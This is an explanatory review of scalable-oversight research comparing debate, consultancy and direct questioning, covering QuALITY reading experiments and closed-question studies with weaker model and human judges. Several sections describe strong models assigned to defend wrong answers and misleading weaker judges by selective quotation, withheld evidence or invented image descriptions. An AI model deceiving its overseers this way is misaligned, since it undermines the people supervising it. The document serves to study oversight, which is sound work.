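# When debate beats other ways of overseeing AI: how the ranking changes with the task and with what the judge can see

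## Debate, consultancy and direct questioning, and what a reversal is

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. Developers train today's language models partly on feedback. A person or another model rates an answer, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. This works only as far as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. When raters can't, training produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

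An oversight protocol is a set of rules for how strong models help a weaker judge, who may be a person or a less capable model. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Researchers compare both with direct questioning, in which the judge answers alone.

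Debate clearly beat both consultancy and direct questioning in most experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate often gave little or no gain over direct questioning, and some judges did worse with debate.

The evidence comes from research settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

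### Testing supervision with known answers

Researchers can't tell whether supervision worked if nobody can check the model's answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this, which she called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model without help from the more capable group. Researchers then compare the results with the more capable group's judgments, which they treat as the standard.

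Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version without experts, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects, or questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. On the exam questions, participants alone and the model alone each scored 57%, and participants with the model scored 75%. On the timed reading questions, participants alone scored 49%, the model alone 59%, and participants with the model 77%. The researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task because that person did far better alone than the model did, and so could not be used to test weak supervision. They acknowledge that this selection could bias the result.

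Most later experiments still use questions with known answers, but only to measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Many also replace the human judge with a weaker language model, which is cheaper and faster. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, withhold the answers from debate training as well, arguing that anyone with such answers would train on them directly and not need a judge.

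The method's weakness is that it uses questions with checkable answers as a substitute for questions without them. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had, in effect, already received some training on the task. Oversight matters most on tasks for which a model has had no such training.

### One question under each protocol

In a short story invented for this example, a lighthouse keeper leaves the lamp unlit on the last night. The question is why he does this. Option A is that he has run out of oil, and option B is that he wants the supply ship to turn back. The story supports B.

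In **direct questioning**, the judge sees the question and the two options, but not the story, and picks one. When the story is fiction, the judge is close to guessing. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with science fiction stories, judges began 91% of debates by giving each option a probability between 45% and 55%. If a model judge scored well above 50%, that would suggest the story was in its training data. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, use this baseline partly to detect such cases.

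In **full-access questioning**, the judge reads the whole story and again answers alone. The score estimates how well this judge could do with nothing hidden. The gap between this score and the direct-questioning score is roughly how much a protocol could improve on direct questioning.

**Debate.** Two copies of a strong model read the story, and the experimenters tell one to defend A and the other to defend B. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. In each later round, they read the transcript so far and write again. For example, B's debater might quote a line in which the keeper taps a full oil tank, and A's might quote an earlier complaint about late deliveries. Software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, which assures the judge that the line exists but not that it means what the debater claims. The judge then picks A or B from the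 transcript. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters and judges were mostly people, let the judge comment after each round and decide when to stop.

In **assigned consultancy**, one model reads the story, and a coin toss decides which answer it must defend. The judge reads its argument, asks questions ("Was there any oil left?"), reads the replies and picks an answer. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads about the same amount under both protocols. Experiments with model judges usually run every question once with each assignment instead and average the two scores.

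The consultant therefore defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the model argues as persuasively for a falsehood as for the truth. The even split also prevents a judge from scoring well just by agreeing. If the consultant defends the correct answer on a share *p* of questions, a judge who always agrees scores *p*. In an online discussion of the design, one of the debate experimenters gave the example of a consultant that is right 90% of the time, which would let such a judge score 90% without supervising anything. At *p* = 0.5, a judge who agrees at any fixed rate *d*, whatever the truth, scores 0.5*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*) = 0.5, so a judge can only do better than half by telling good arguments from bad ones.

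Assigned consultancy is easy for debate to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that it is probably a weak baseline. It also differs from ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept an answer the model chose.

**Open consultancy.** The model chooses its own side. Having read the story, it would presumably choose B, argue for it and take the judge's questions. Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed this as the baseline that debate ought to beat. He argued that a model trained to be as convincing as possible will pick the true side wherever truth is easier to argue for, even if the model is inclined to deceive. The argument fails where a falsehood is just as easy to defend, and a critic replying to the post thought this likely when a non-expert hears only one side. Scores under open consultancy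 also depend on how often the consultant is right, so they are not directly comparable with scores from consultancy where the side is assigned.

In **open debate**, one debater defends the answer it would give by itself, here B, and the other must defend A whatever it would have answered. Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned debates and identified the debater whose side matched the model's own answer. The judge's task was unchanged, but they could now measure how often the judge sided with the model's own answer when that answer was wrong.

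**Proposer-critic debate** needs no answer options. The proposer writes an answer and argues for it. The critic reads the answer and says whether it agrees and why. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct. If the proposer is right about the keeper's motive, both models can say so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares this format with a baseline of open consultancy, because the two differ only in the critic and neither forces a model to defend an answer it rejects.

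*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) objects that debate assumes one of the two models will argue for the correct answer, although oversight matters most when neither model is trustworthy. Experiments that offer two options and assign each model a side satisfy this assumption by design. But in proposer-critic debate the critic is free to agree with the proposer, so a mistaken critic can endorse a wrong answer, and then the judge hears no case against it.

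### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

In the lighthouse example, the judge is at a disadvantage because it has not read the story. This is called information asymmetry, which means that the debaters have material the judge cannot see. A reading task set up this way is called a hidden-passage task.

A capability gap is a difference in how well the judge and the debaters can answer a question, even when they see the same information. For example, they may all see the same logic puzzle with two candidate solutions, but the debaters may solve such puzzles more often. Questions like this, with answer options and no source text, are called closed questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap formally. The judge has capability κ<sub>J</sub> and the two models have κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub>, where higher capability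 means higher accuracy when answering alone. A gap exists if κ<sub>J</sub> < max(κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>), meaning at least one of the models would outscore the judge. In the stronger version, both would.

Debate can help the judge in different ways in the two cases. When the judge can't see the story, each verified quotation reveals part of it. Michael and colleagues observe that an endless debate would reveal all of it, which is why they deducted points from their judges for every extra round. Quotations don't help a judge who already has the whole puzzle but can't solve it, so the arguments have to improve the judge's reasoning.

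The baselines also change on a closed question, where direct questioning already gives the judge all the material, so there is no separate full-access score. Beating direct questioning on a hidden-passage task shows that the debate conveyed something about the passage. To beat it on a closed question, the debate must help the judge with material the judge already has, which is much harder and closer to what advocates of debate hope for.

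Researchers disagree about whether a gap in information or a gap in capability better represents how future AI systems will differ from their judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call the hidden passage an artificial limit and expect advanced systems to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Jiang and colleagues call information asymmetry a poor proxy for a capability gap, since even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a falsehood too sophisticated for it to follow. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues instead that AI's advantage over people is likely to lie less in computation than in learning facts that people have not learned. If so, hiding information from the judge is a less artificial test than it looks. But when a model has learned a fact in training, software has no passage to check its quotations against, so hidden-passage tasks probably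 still make debate look more effective than it would be in practice.

Some experiments fall between the two types. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a strong model debate scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, with non-experts and weaker models as judges. No text was hidden from the judges, but the human judges presumably lacked facts as well as skill. The timed readers in the study by Bowman and colleagues had the text but too little time to read it.

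### Sign reversal and vanishing advantage

Suppose one judge produced these accuracies, which are invented.

| Protocol | Hidden-passage task | Closed questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 80% | 70% |
| Assigned consultancy | 65% | 69% |
| Direct questioning | 52% | 76% |

Debate beats direct questioning by 28 points on the hidden-passage task but loses to it by 6 points on closed questions. This is a sign reversal, where one protocol beats another on one type of task and loses to it on another. Debate beats assigned consultancy by 15 points on the hidden-passage task but by only 1 point on closed questions. This is a vanishing advantage, meaning a clear lead on one type of task and a rough tie on the other.

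With a sign reversal, a supervisor who uses debate for everything gets more closed questions wrong than one who lets the judge answer alone, so the supervisor needs to know the type of task before choosing a method. If debate's advantage merely vanishes, using debate everywhere doesn't reduce accuracy, and the supervisor only has to decide whether a second model is worth paying for.

The two claims also need different evidence. Showing a sign reversal requires two differences in opposite directions, each too large to put down to chance. Showing that an advantage vanishes requires evidence that the second difference is small. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small experiment can miss a large difference.

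Debate's ranking also depends on the protocol it is compared with. In the nine-task study by Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but its results against direct questioning varied by type. The invented figures illustrate one possible reason. Debate drops by 10 points between the two columns, but direct questioning gains 24 because the lone judge can see everything on closed questions. A reversal like this can result more from a stronger baseline than from worse debates.

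## Experiments where the judge cannot see the passage

Most of the evidence that debate helps when the judge cannot see the passage comes from one set of reading questions, QuALITY. The first debate experiments on QuALITY found no benefit.

### The stories and the quotations

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The question writers read each story in full. Other people then tried the questions, some with 45 seconds to look at the story and some with unlimited time. Debate researchers mostly use the hard questions, which most of the 45-second readers got wrong and the readers with unlimited time got right. They usually cut the four options to two, keeping the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers with unlimited time found most tempting.

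The stories suit debate experiments because human judges who cannot read them are close to guessing, and because they are too long for the debaters to quote in full. A long story also usually contains some line that makes the wrong answer look plausible. This matters when the debaters are language models, because Khan and colleagues found that on many other question sets, a model told to defend a wrong answer often conceded or admitted its mistake, which gave the judge the answer.

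A simple program verifies quotations by searching the story for the words that a debater has put in tags, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. If it doesn't find them, the judge sees the quotation marked as unverified and is instructed not to trust it. The program can detect an invented quotation, but it can't show what a debater has left out.

### Judges who could skim the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus for every judge they convinced, and a larger one if the answer they were assigned was wrong. The writers did not see or respond to the opposing argument.

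The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition. For about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that hurried readers had often chosen and unhurried readers had rated most tempting. On those questions, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

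Answers to a follow-up survey fit this pattern. Workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 91 workers who replied, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The researchers suspected that one turn was too little because nobody had to answer an opponent. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they had new writers add a counter-argument to each original argument. They also used better judges, the more accurate half of 32 freelancers from a pilot. These 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could again consult the story. They judged each question once after the opening material and again after the second round, and could abstain.

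After the second round, judges with the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for judges who also read the arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, the figures fell to 66.7% and 64.7%, because judges abstained on about a fifth of questions. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Under the new payments, judges who read the counter-arguments improved by about 4 points between their first and second judgments, compared with about 3 points for those who saw only the extra quotations.

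The experiments in both papers tested a narrower claim than the one in their titles, that debate doesn't help. The judges could read at least part of the story, so the passage was not truly hidden, and those in the main comparison group also had the quotations chosen by both sides. The experiments therefore measured how much written arguments help a judge who already has that text and the best quotations for each answer. In the later experiments, a judge working alone had neither the story nor the quotations, so any benefit from the quotations counted towards debate.

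### Judges who saw only arguments and quotations

Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who saw the question, the two options, the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation, so the two together could show the judge about 1.8% of an average story in each round. The 19 participants, all at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team.

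Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that someone with full access to the passage would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. The two groups were not perfectly comparable, because debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, when some participants had changed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the difference in accuracy was still significant, but barely (*p* = 0.0487).

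They also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with people still judging. Judge accuracy was 78% over 87 debates and 80% over 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

Michael and colleagues gave three possible reasons why human debate had worked for them but not for Parrish and colleagues. Their judges could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters. The debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect a reply. Judges could also ask questions. The experiment changed all three conditions at once, so it cannot show which one mattered. Later experiments, described below, found little benefit from extra rounds or from the judge's questions, which makes the judges' lack of access to the story the most likely reason. Michael and colleagues also compared debate with a single consultant, instead of with a judge who had both sides' quotations.

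In another experiment from 2023, copies of Anthropic's model Claude 2 served as debaters and judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and the judge saw only the two arguments and their quotations. On 500 test questions, the judge scored 73.1%, compared with 67.2% when it saw no arguments. The experimenter then trained the debaters to win and the judge to pick the correct answer. After 50 training steps, the judge scored 77.7% on the test questions, while a judge trained without arguments stayed at 67.0%.

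The lone judge did far better than chance even without the passage. The test questions were a random sample of QuALITY, not just the hard ones, and some were about magazine articles, so Claude 2 could probably answer many from general knowledge or by rejecting an implausible option. This left less room for debate to improve accuracy. The experiment didn't compare debate with consultancy, but it showed that two arguments written separately can help a judge who can't see the text.

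Khan and colleagues ran the largest test with human judges. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the most convincing one. The researchers hired 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. The researchers did not choose judges by accuracy, because a real supervisor would have no answer key. After five weeks of trial runs, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 new questions. The researchers also tested model judges, including GPT-4-Turbo.

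| Judge | Direct questioning | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Full-access questioning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60% figure for people comes from a separate batch of only 24 questions, and the 89% figure comes from the people who originally checked the hard QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues used only questions that all of the unhurried readers had answered correctly. Careful readers would probably score above 89% on those, which suggests that debate did not bring judges level with people who had read the story.

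For the model judge, the researchers also calculated how much of the gap between direct and full-access questioning each protocol closed:

(protocol accuracy − direct accuracy) / (full-access accuracy − direct accuracy)

By this measure, debate closed about 60% of the gap and assigned consultancy about 13%.

Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy whether they only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) or could comment between rounds (*p* = 0.048). Commenting did not raise their accuracy in debates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected comments to steer the debaters towards whatever the judges were unsure about.

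Kenton and colleagues (2024) then checked whether the result held with other models and another set of texts. They sampled 128 questions from the 400 QuALITY questions selected by Khan and colleagues, and another 128 from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 acted as debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5, the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5, and the much smaller Gemma 7B.

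The researchers pooled the two sets with a third, made from science questions, to test significance. Debate beat both assigned consultancy and direct questioning for every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than when it answered alone. A judge apparently needs some minimum ability before it can benefit from a debate, even one that contains information it lacks.

Full-access questioning, in which the judge has the whole article, beat every other protocol for all four judges. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did better this way than with a stronger model's selection from the article. A supervisor who can give the judge the text should therefore do so. Debate is useful only when this is impossible, for example because there is too much to read.

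BoolQ is a less demanding test of debate than QuALITY. A language model judge has probably learned many of the facts in Wikipedia during training, so hiding the article withholds less from it. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may not need the article at all.

### Why debate helped

These results have two possible explanations. Debate may work as a form of search, in which the debaters find the few lines that matter, the software confirms that the lines are real, and the judge decides the answer from them. Or it may work because the debaters oppose each other, so neither can mislead the judge by quoting selectively. If the first explanation is right, debate should add much less on tasks with no text to search. If the second is right, opposition might also help with other kinds of evidence that a model could hide.

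Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed by giving a GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts with only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers explained that a model defending the wrong answer can lie in its own words, but can only quote what is in the story. They used both in their main experiment because people find transcripts with arguments more natural to read.

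The human judges also relied on the quotations. Of the 16 who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. Khan and colleagues read through the debates that judges got wrong and found that in 67% of them, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. These findings fit the earlier results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges gained about 5 points from quotations and nothing from the arguments.

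The debaters' search for quotations also explains why longer debates did not help. Later rounds add little if the debaters present their best quotations at the start, but judges should do better after the debaters have answered each other if rebuttal matters. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) judges were equally accurate with one turn and two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that pointing out the flaws in an opponent's answer may give no advantage on QuALITY.

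The evidence on rounds is weaker for human judges. Only the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues compared people's judgments before and after a rebuttal, and those people could see the story. None of the judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. Michael and colleagues blamed a quarter of the mistakes in their human debates on judges who stopped after one round, but this means little without knowing how often judges who stopped that early were right. The model debaters may also have wasted their extra rounds, since Khan and colleagues often saw them repeat quotations when they could have found new ones.

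Search alone does not easily explain why debate beat consultancy, because a consultant can search the story just as well as a debater. In the human experiments by Michael and colleagues, consultants showed the judge more of the story, 5.8% on average against 3.5% in debates, partly because consultancies ran longer. Judges in consultancies were still right less often than judges in debates.

The reason seems to be that the consultants chose what to show the judge. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Participants discussed their methods in regular feedback sessions. A consultant asked for evidence on the other side could reply that the story had none, and could benefit from seeming cooperative if the judge became suspicious. Judges learned to ask for the lines around a quotation, or for extracts from parts of the story that the consultant had not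 mentioned. They also put their own version of the opposing case to the consultant and asked for evidence against it.

These questions often failed. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 wrong judgments in human consultancies. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of the wrong judgments in their consultancies, where the consultant was a model. As they point out, a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists.

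In the lighthouse example, a consultant who has to argue that the keeper ran out of oil would quote the keeper's complaint about late deliveries and never mention the full tank, so the judge would have no reason to ask about it. In a debate, the other side would quote the line about the tank in its opening argument, even without having read the misleading argument, because that line is the best evidence for its own answer.

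This may be why opposition can matter even though extra rounds don't. Two debaters with opposite goals pick different lines from the passage, and the judge sees both sets after a single round. The Claude 2 experiment worked this way, since neither debater saw what the other had written.

The GPT-4 results also suggest that opposition matters most when a lone consultant is good at misleading people. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, so an opponent had little deception to expose. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. Its debates revealed 127 characters of new quotation per round, against 362 in human debates, and about a third of the quoted text was repeated.

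When Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected its most convincing drafts, debate had a clear lead. As they selected from more drafts, judges became less accurate with consultancy and more accurate with debate. Selection had made consultants better at defending wrong answers relative to correct ones, and had the opposite effect on debaters. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate on tasks with a hidden text, but the effect was smaller.

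Debate seems to beat direct questioning on these tasks mostly because it gives the judge relevant excerpts from a text the judge can't read, and to beat assigned consultancy mostly because both sides choose which excerpts the judge sees. There is little sign so far that the debaters' replies to each other add much, at least when the judge is a model.

A further experiment could test this more directly by giving judges quotations chosen by a model with no side to defend, which none of these studies did. If such quotations worked as well as a debate, opposition would add nothing as long as the model searched honestly. But a supervisor who can't see the text couldn't check that it had, and a dishonest model working alone could leave out the full oil tank, just as a consultant can.

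## Experiments where judge and debaters see the same question

If debate helps mainly because the debaters search a text for the judge, it should help much less when there is no text to search. Kenton and colleagues published the broadest test of this in 2024, covering nine tasks. Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge. On the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate still beat assigned consultancy but rarely beat a judge who answered alone.

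### Nine tasks and four judges

| Task type | Question set | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage | QuALITY | Questions about long stories |
| Hidden passage | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden passage | GPQA with explanations | Graduate-level science questions; only the debaters see an expert's explanation of the answer |
| Closed | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions without the explanation |
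| Closed | MMLU | High-school and college exam questions from many subjects |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods |
| Closed | GSM8K | School mathematics problems, with short programs as answers |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles |
| Image | MMMU | College-level questions that combine text and images |

The researchers drew 128 questions from each set and turned each one into a choice between two answers. Where a set had more than two options, they generally kept the correct one and picked a wrong one at random. A random wrong answer is often easy to reject, so this probably helped judges who worked alone. For QuALITY, the researchers instead reused questions whose wrong answer had tempted careful readers.

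Gemini Pro 1.5 again served as debater and consultant, and the judges were the same four models as on the reading tasks. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images, so it was the only judge on MMMU.

Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. In each debate round, both debaters wrote at the same time. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts and picked the one it found most persuasive. The debaters could reason in private first, but the judge saw only their arguments, which were limited to 150 words. The judge then had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

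To compare two protocols, the researchers used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles which result belongs to which protocol. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The researchers called a difference significant if its *p*-value was below 0.05.

### Debate against consultancy and against no help

Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies in charts. In the text, they state which was higher where the difference was clear, and they give *p*-values for three of the comparisons with direct questioning.

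| Task type | Judge | Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate compared with direct questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Gemma 7B | Better | Worse |
| Closed | GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Closed | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Closed | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |
| Image (MMMU) | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better, but significance unclear | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

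The entry for consultancy on MMMU is unclear because the paper's main text reports that consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols, but an appendix reports that the difference between debate and consultancy did not have a low *p*-value there. MMMU had only 128 questions, compared with 640 closed questions, so a real difference would have been harder to detect.

On closed questions, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was more accurate when it answered without help than when it judged a debate. The same was true of Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Both judges were even less accurate with consultancy than with debate.

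The researchers give little weight to either loss. They think Gemma 7B is probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 is no weaker than the debaters, so its results are little evidence of whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model. Debate brought a small benefit or none for the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which have roughly similar ability.

The results with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge are easy to set aside, but those with Gemma 7B are not. The debaters were always copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, so Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also faced the largest capability gap. The experiment can't show whether Gemma 7B lacked some minimum ability that any judge needs, or whether the debaters were too much more capable than it was. A better judge would solve the first problem, but the second would make debate less useful as the capability gap between AI systems and their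 human judges grows, which is when its advocates want to use it.

In a similar set-up, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that judges did better on TruthfulQA as their general capability rose, while the debaters' results stayed flat. The flat results are unsurprising, since one debater's win is the other's loss. The paper calls the result promising because it suggests that a capable judge could avoid being misled by very persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge would also get more TruthfulQA questions right alone, so rising accuracy doesn't show that the debates helped.

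Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strength in 512 one-round debates, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess, based on how often it persuaded the judge. On closed questions, the ratings were closer together than on tasks with a hidden text, and the judge's accuracy depended less on who was debating. The researchers suggest that a judge relies more on debaters who have information the judge can't get any other way.

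In the same debates, arguing for the correct answer was often easier than arguing for the wrong one, especially on closed questions. Advocates of debate hope that truth has this kind of advantage, but the judge could see the whole question and may have favoured the correct answer before reading any argument. If so, the honest debater would often win without having taught the judge anything.

The models' developers had already trained them to be honest, which may also have helped the honest side by making the models worse at defending wrong answers. A debater more skilled at defending wrong answers might mislead the judge more often, and debate would then compare even less well with direct questioning.

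Results on questions about images depend on whether the judge can see the image. On MMMU, the judge could see it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the judge was "blind" and relied on the debaters' descriptions, so that experiment is closer to a hidden-passage task. In most reading experiments, software can check the debaters' quotations against the story, but the blind judge had no such check on descriptions. The paper warns that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that are not in the picture.

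### Why the debates added so little

Kenton and colleagues changed several features of the experiment one at a time to see whether a poor set-up was to blame.

- **Rounds.** As on the reading tasks, judges were about as accurate after one round as after three.
- **Drafts.** Choosing the best of four drafts made Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive, according to its Elo rating, but did not make judges noticeably more accurate than a single draft did.
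- **Turn order.** It made no significant difference whether the debaters wrote at the same time or one after the other.
- **Examples.** Showing the judge six worked examples brought no significant improvement.
- **Reasoning aloud.** Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy.

The result for reasoning aloud surprised the researchers. They suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning follows it and disregards the debaters', which may be better.

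The result on the number of rounds matters more for closed questions than for reading tasks. In a hidden-passage debate, an opening argument can already contain the decisive quotation. On a closed question, a second debater mainly contributes rebuttals, such as pointing out the step where the other side's calculation goes wrong. In a single round with simultaneous turns, neither debater has seen the other's argument, so neither can rebut it. If three rounds are no better than one, the rebuttals either were poor or failed to change the verdict. On the logic puzzles, at least, the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge still chose the wrong answer.

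Kenton and colleagues' main hypothesis is that developers have tuned the judges to answer questions rather than to judge debates. Language models get a great deal of training in answering questions, partly because users ask questions and partly because developers choose training methods by how well models do on question-answering tests. Few training examples involve weighing two opposing arguments. A model might therefore answer a question well but judge a debate about it badly. The researchers suspect that a limited amount of training in judging debates could make debate work better than direct questioning.

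Lack of practice with debates could plausibly lower debate scores on every task, but it doesn't explain why debate helped on some types of task and not on others. The same judges were just as unfamiliar with debates on the reading tasks, where debate beat direct questioning for every judge except Gemma 7B. The simpler explanation is that the reading debates gave judges information they lacked, which helped more than any inexperience hurt.

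Human judges offer another way to test the hypothesis, because nobody has tuned them for answering benchmark questions. Carro and colleagues hid no text from their judges and recorded what each judge believed before and after the debate, to separate what the judge learned from what it already knew. They found that people corrected their judgments through debate and that weaker AI models did not. Judges who started with low confidence benefited more, and high-confidence verdicts after the debate were more reliable. The difference between people and weaker models fits the idea that the model judges, and not only the debates, are part of the problem. It doesn't show that training would fix the models, because they differ from people in many ways besides how they were trained.

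### Earlier attempts without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text before they settled on QuALITY. In the published results of those tests, the judge was the same model as the debaters, and debate did no better than direct questioning. Kenton and colleagues later saw a similar result when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged itself.

Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, explained in an online comment why he thought these attempts had failed. The team had hoped that debate would help a judge score higher than it could alone. Judges weaker than GPT-4 seemed unable to follow debates well enough. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, he thought the transcript mostly added noise, which could only do harm on questions that GPT-4 usually got right alone. If GPT-4 usually got a question wrong, the GPT-4 debaters couldn't produce a valid argument for the correct answer either.

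That argument accounts well for a judge that matches its debaters. The claim that a judge needs a minimum ability to benefit from debate is less certain. In the experiments by Khan's team, GPT-3.5 showed no clear benefit from debate as a judge, even on QuALITY. But in those by Kenton and colleagues, it was the only judge that did significantly better with debate than alone on closed questions. The two teams used different debaters, prompts and questions, so the threshold may depend on these as well as on the judge.

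Valentine did not regard his team's failures as strong evidence, since they had spent only a few weeks on these tasks and had not trained any models for them. He also argued that debate could be useful for oversight even if it never helps a model improve on its own answers, because in oversight the judge is weaker than the debaters. But he proposed a further test for when a model clearly better than GPT-4 existed. Copies of that model would debate in front of a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden from the judge, on tasks where the newer model did much better than GPT-4. If GPT-4 still did no better than it did alone, he would think less of debate.

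### Expert questions on which two models disagree

Later work has moved to harder questions and wider capability gaps. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debate without a fixed structure. Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare debate with a cooperative alternative, in an experiment close to the one Valentine proposed but with different models.

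The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA, and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and HLE has very hard questions from more than 100 subjects. The consultants were two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

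Both consultants first answered each question independently. The researchers kept only questions on which the two disagreed and one was right, which left 620 cases. They then compared four ways of reaching a verdict.

The unaided judge saw the question and all its answer options. In double consultancy, each consultant argued for its own answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge read both. In debate, the consultants had to defend their original answers against each other for five rounds.

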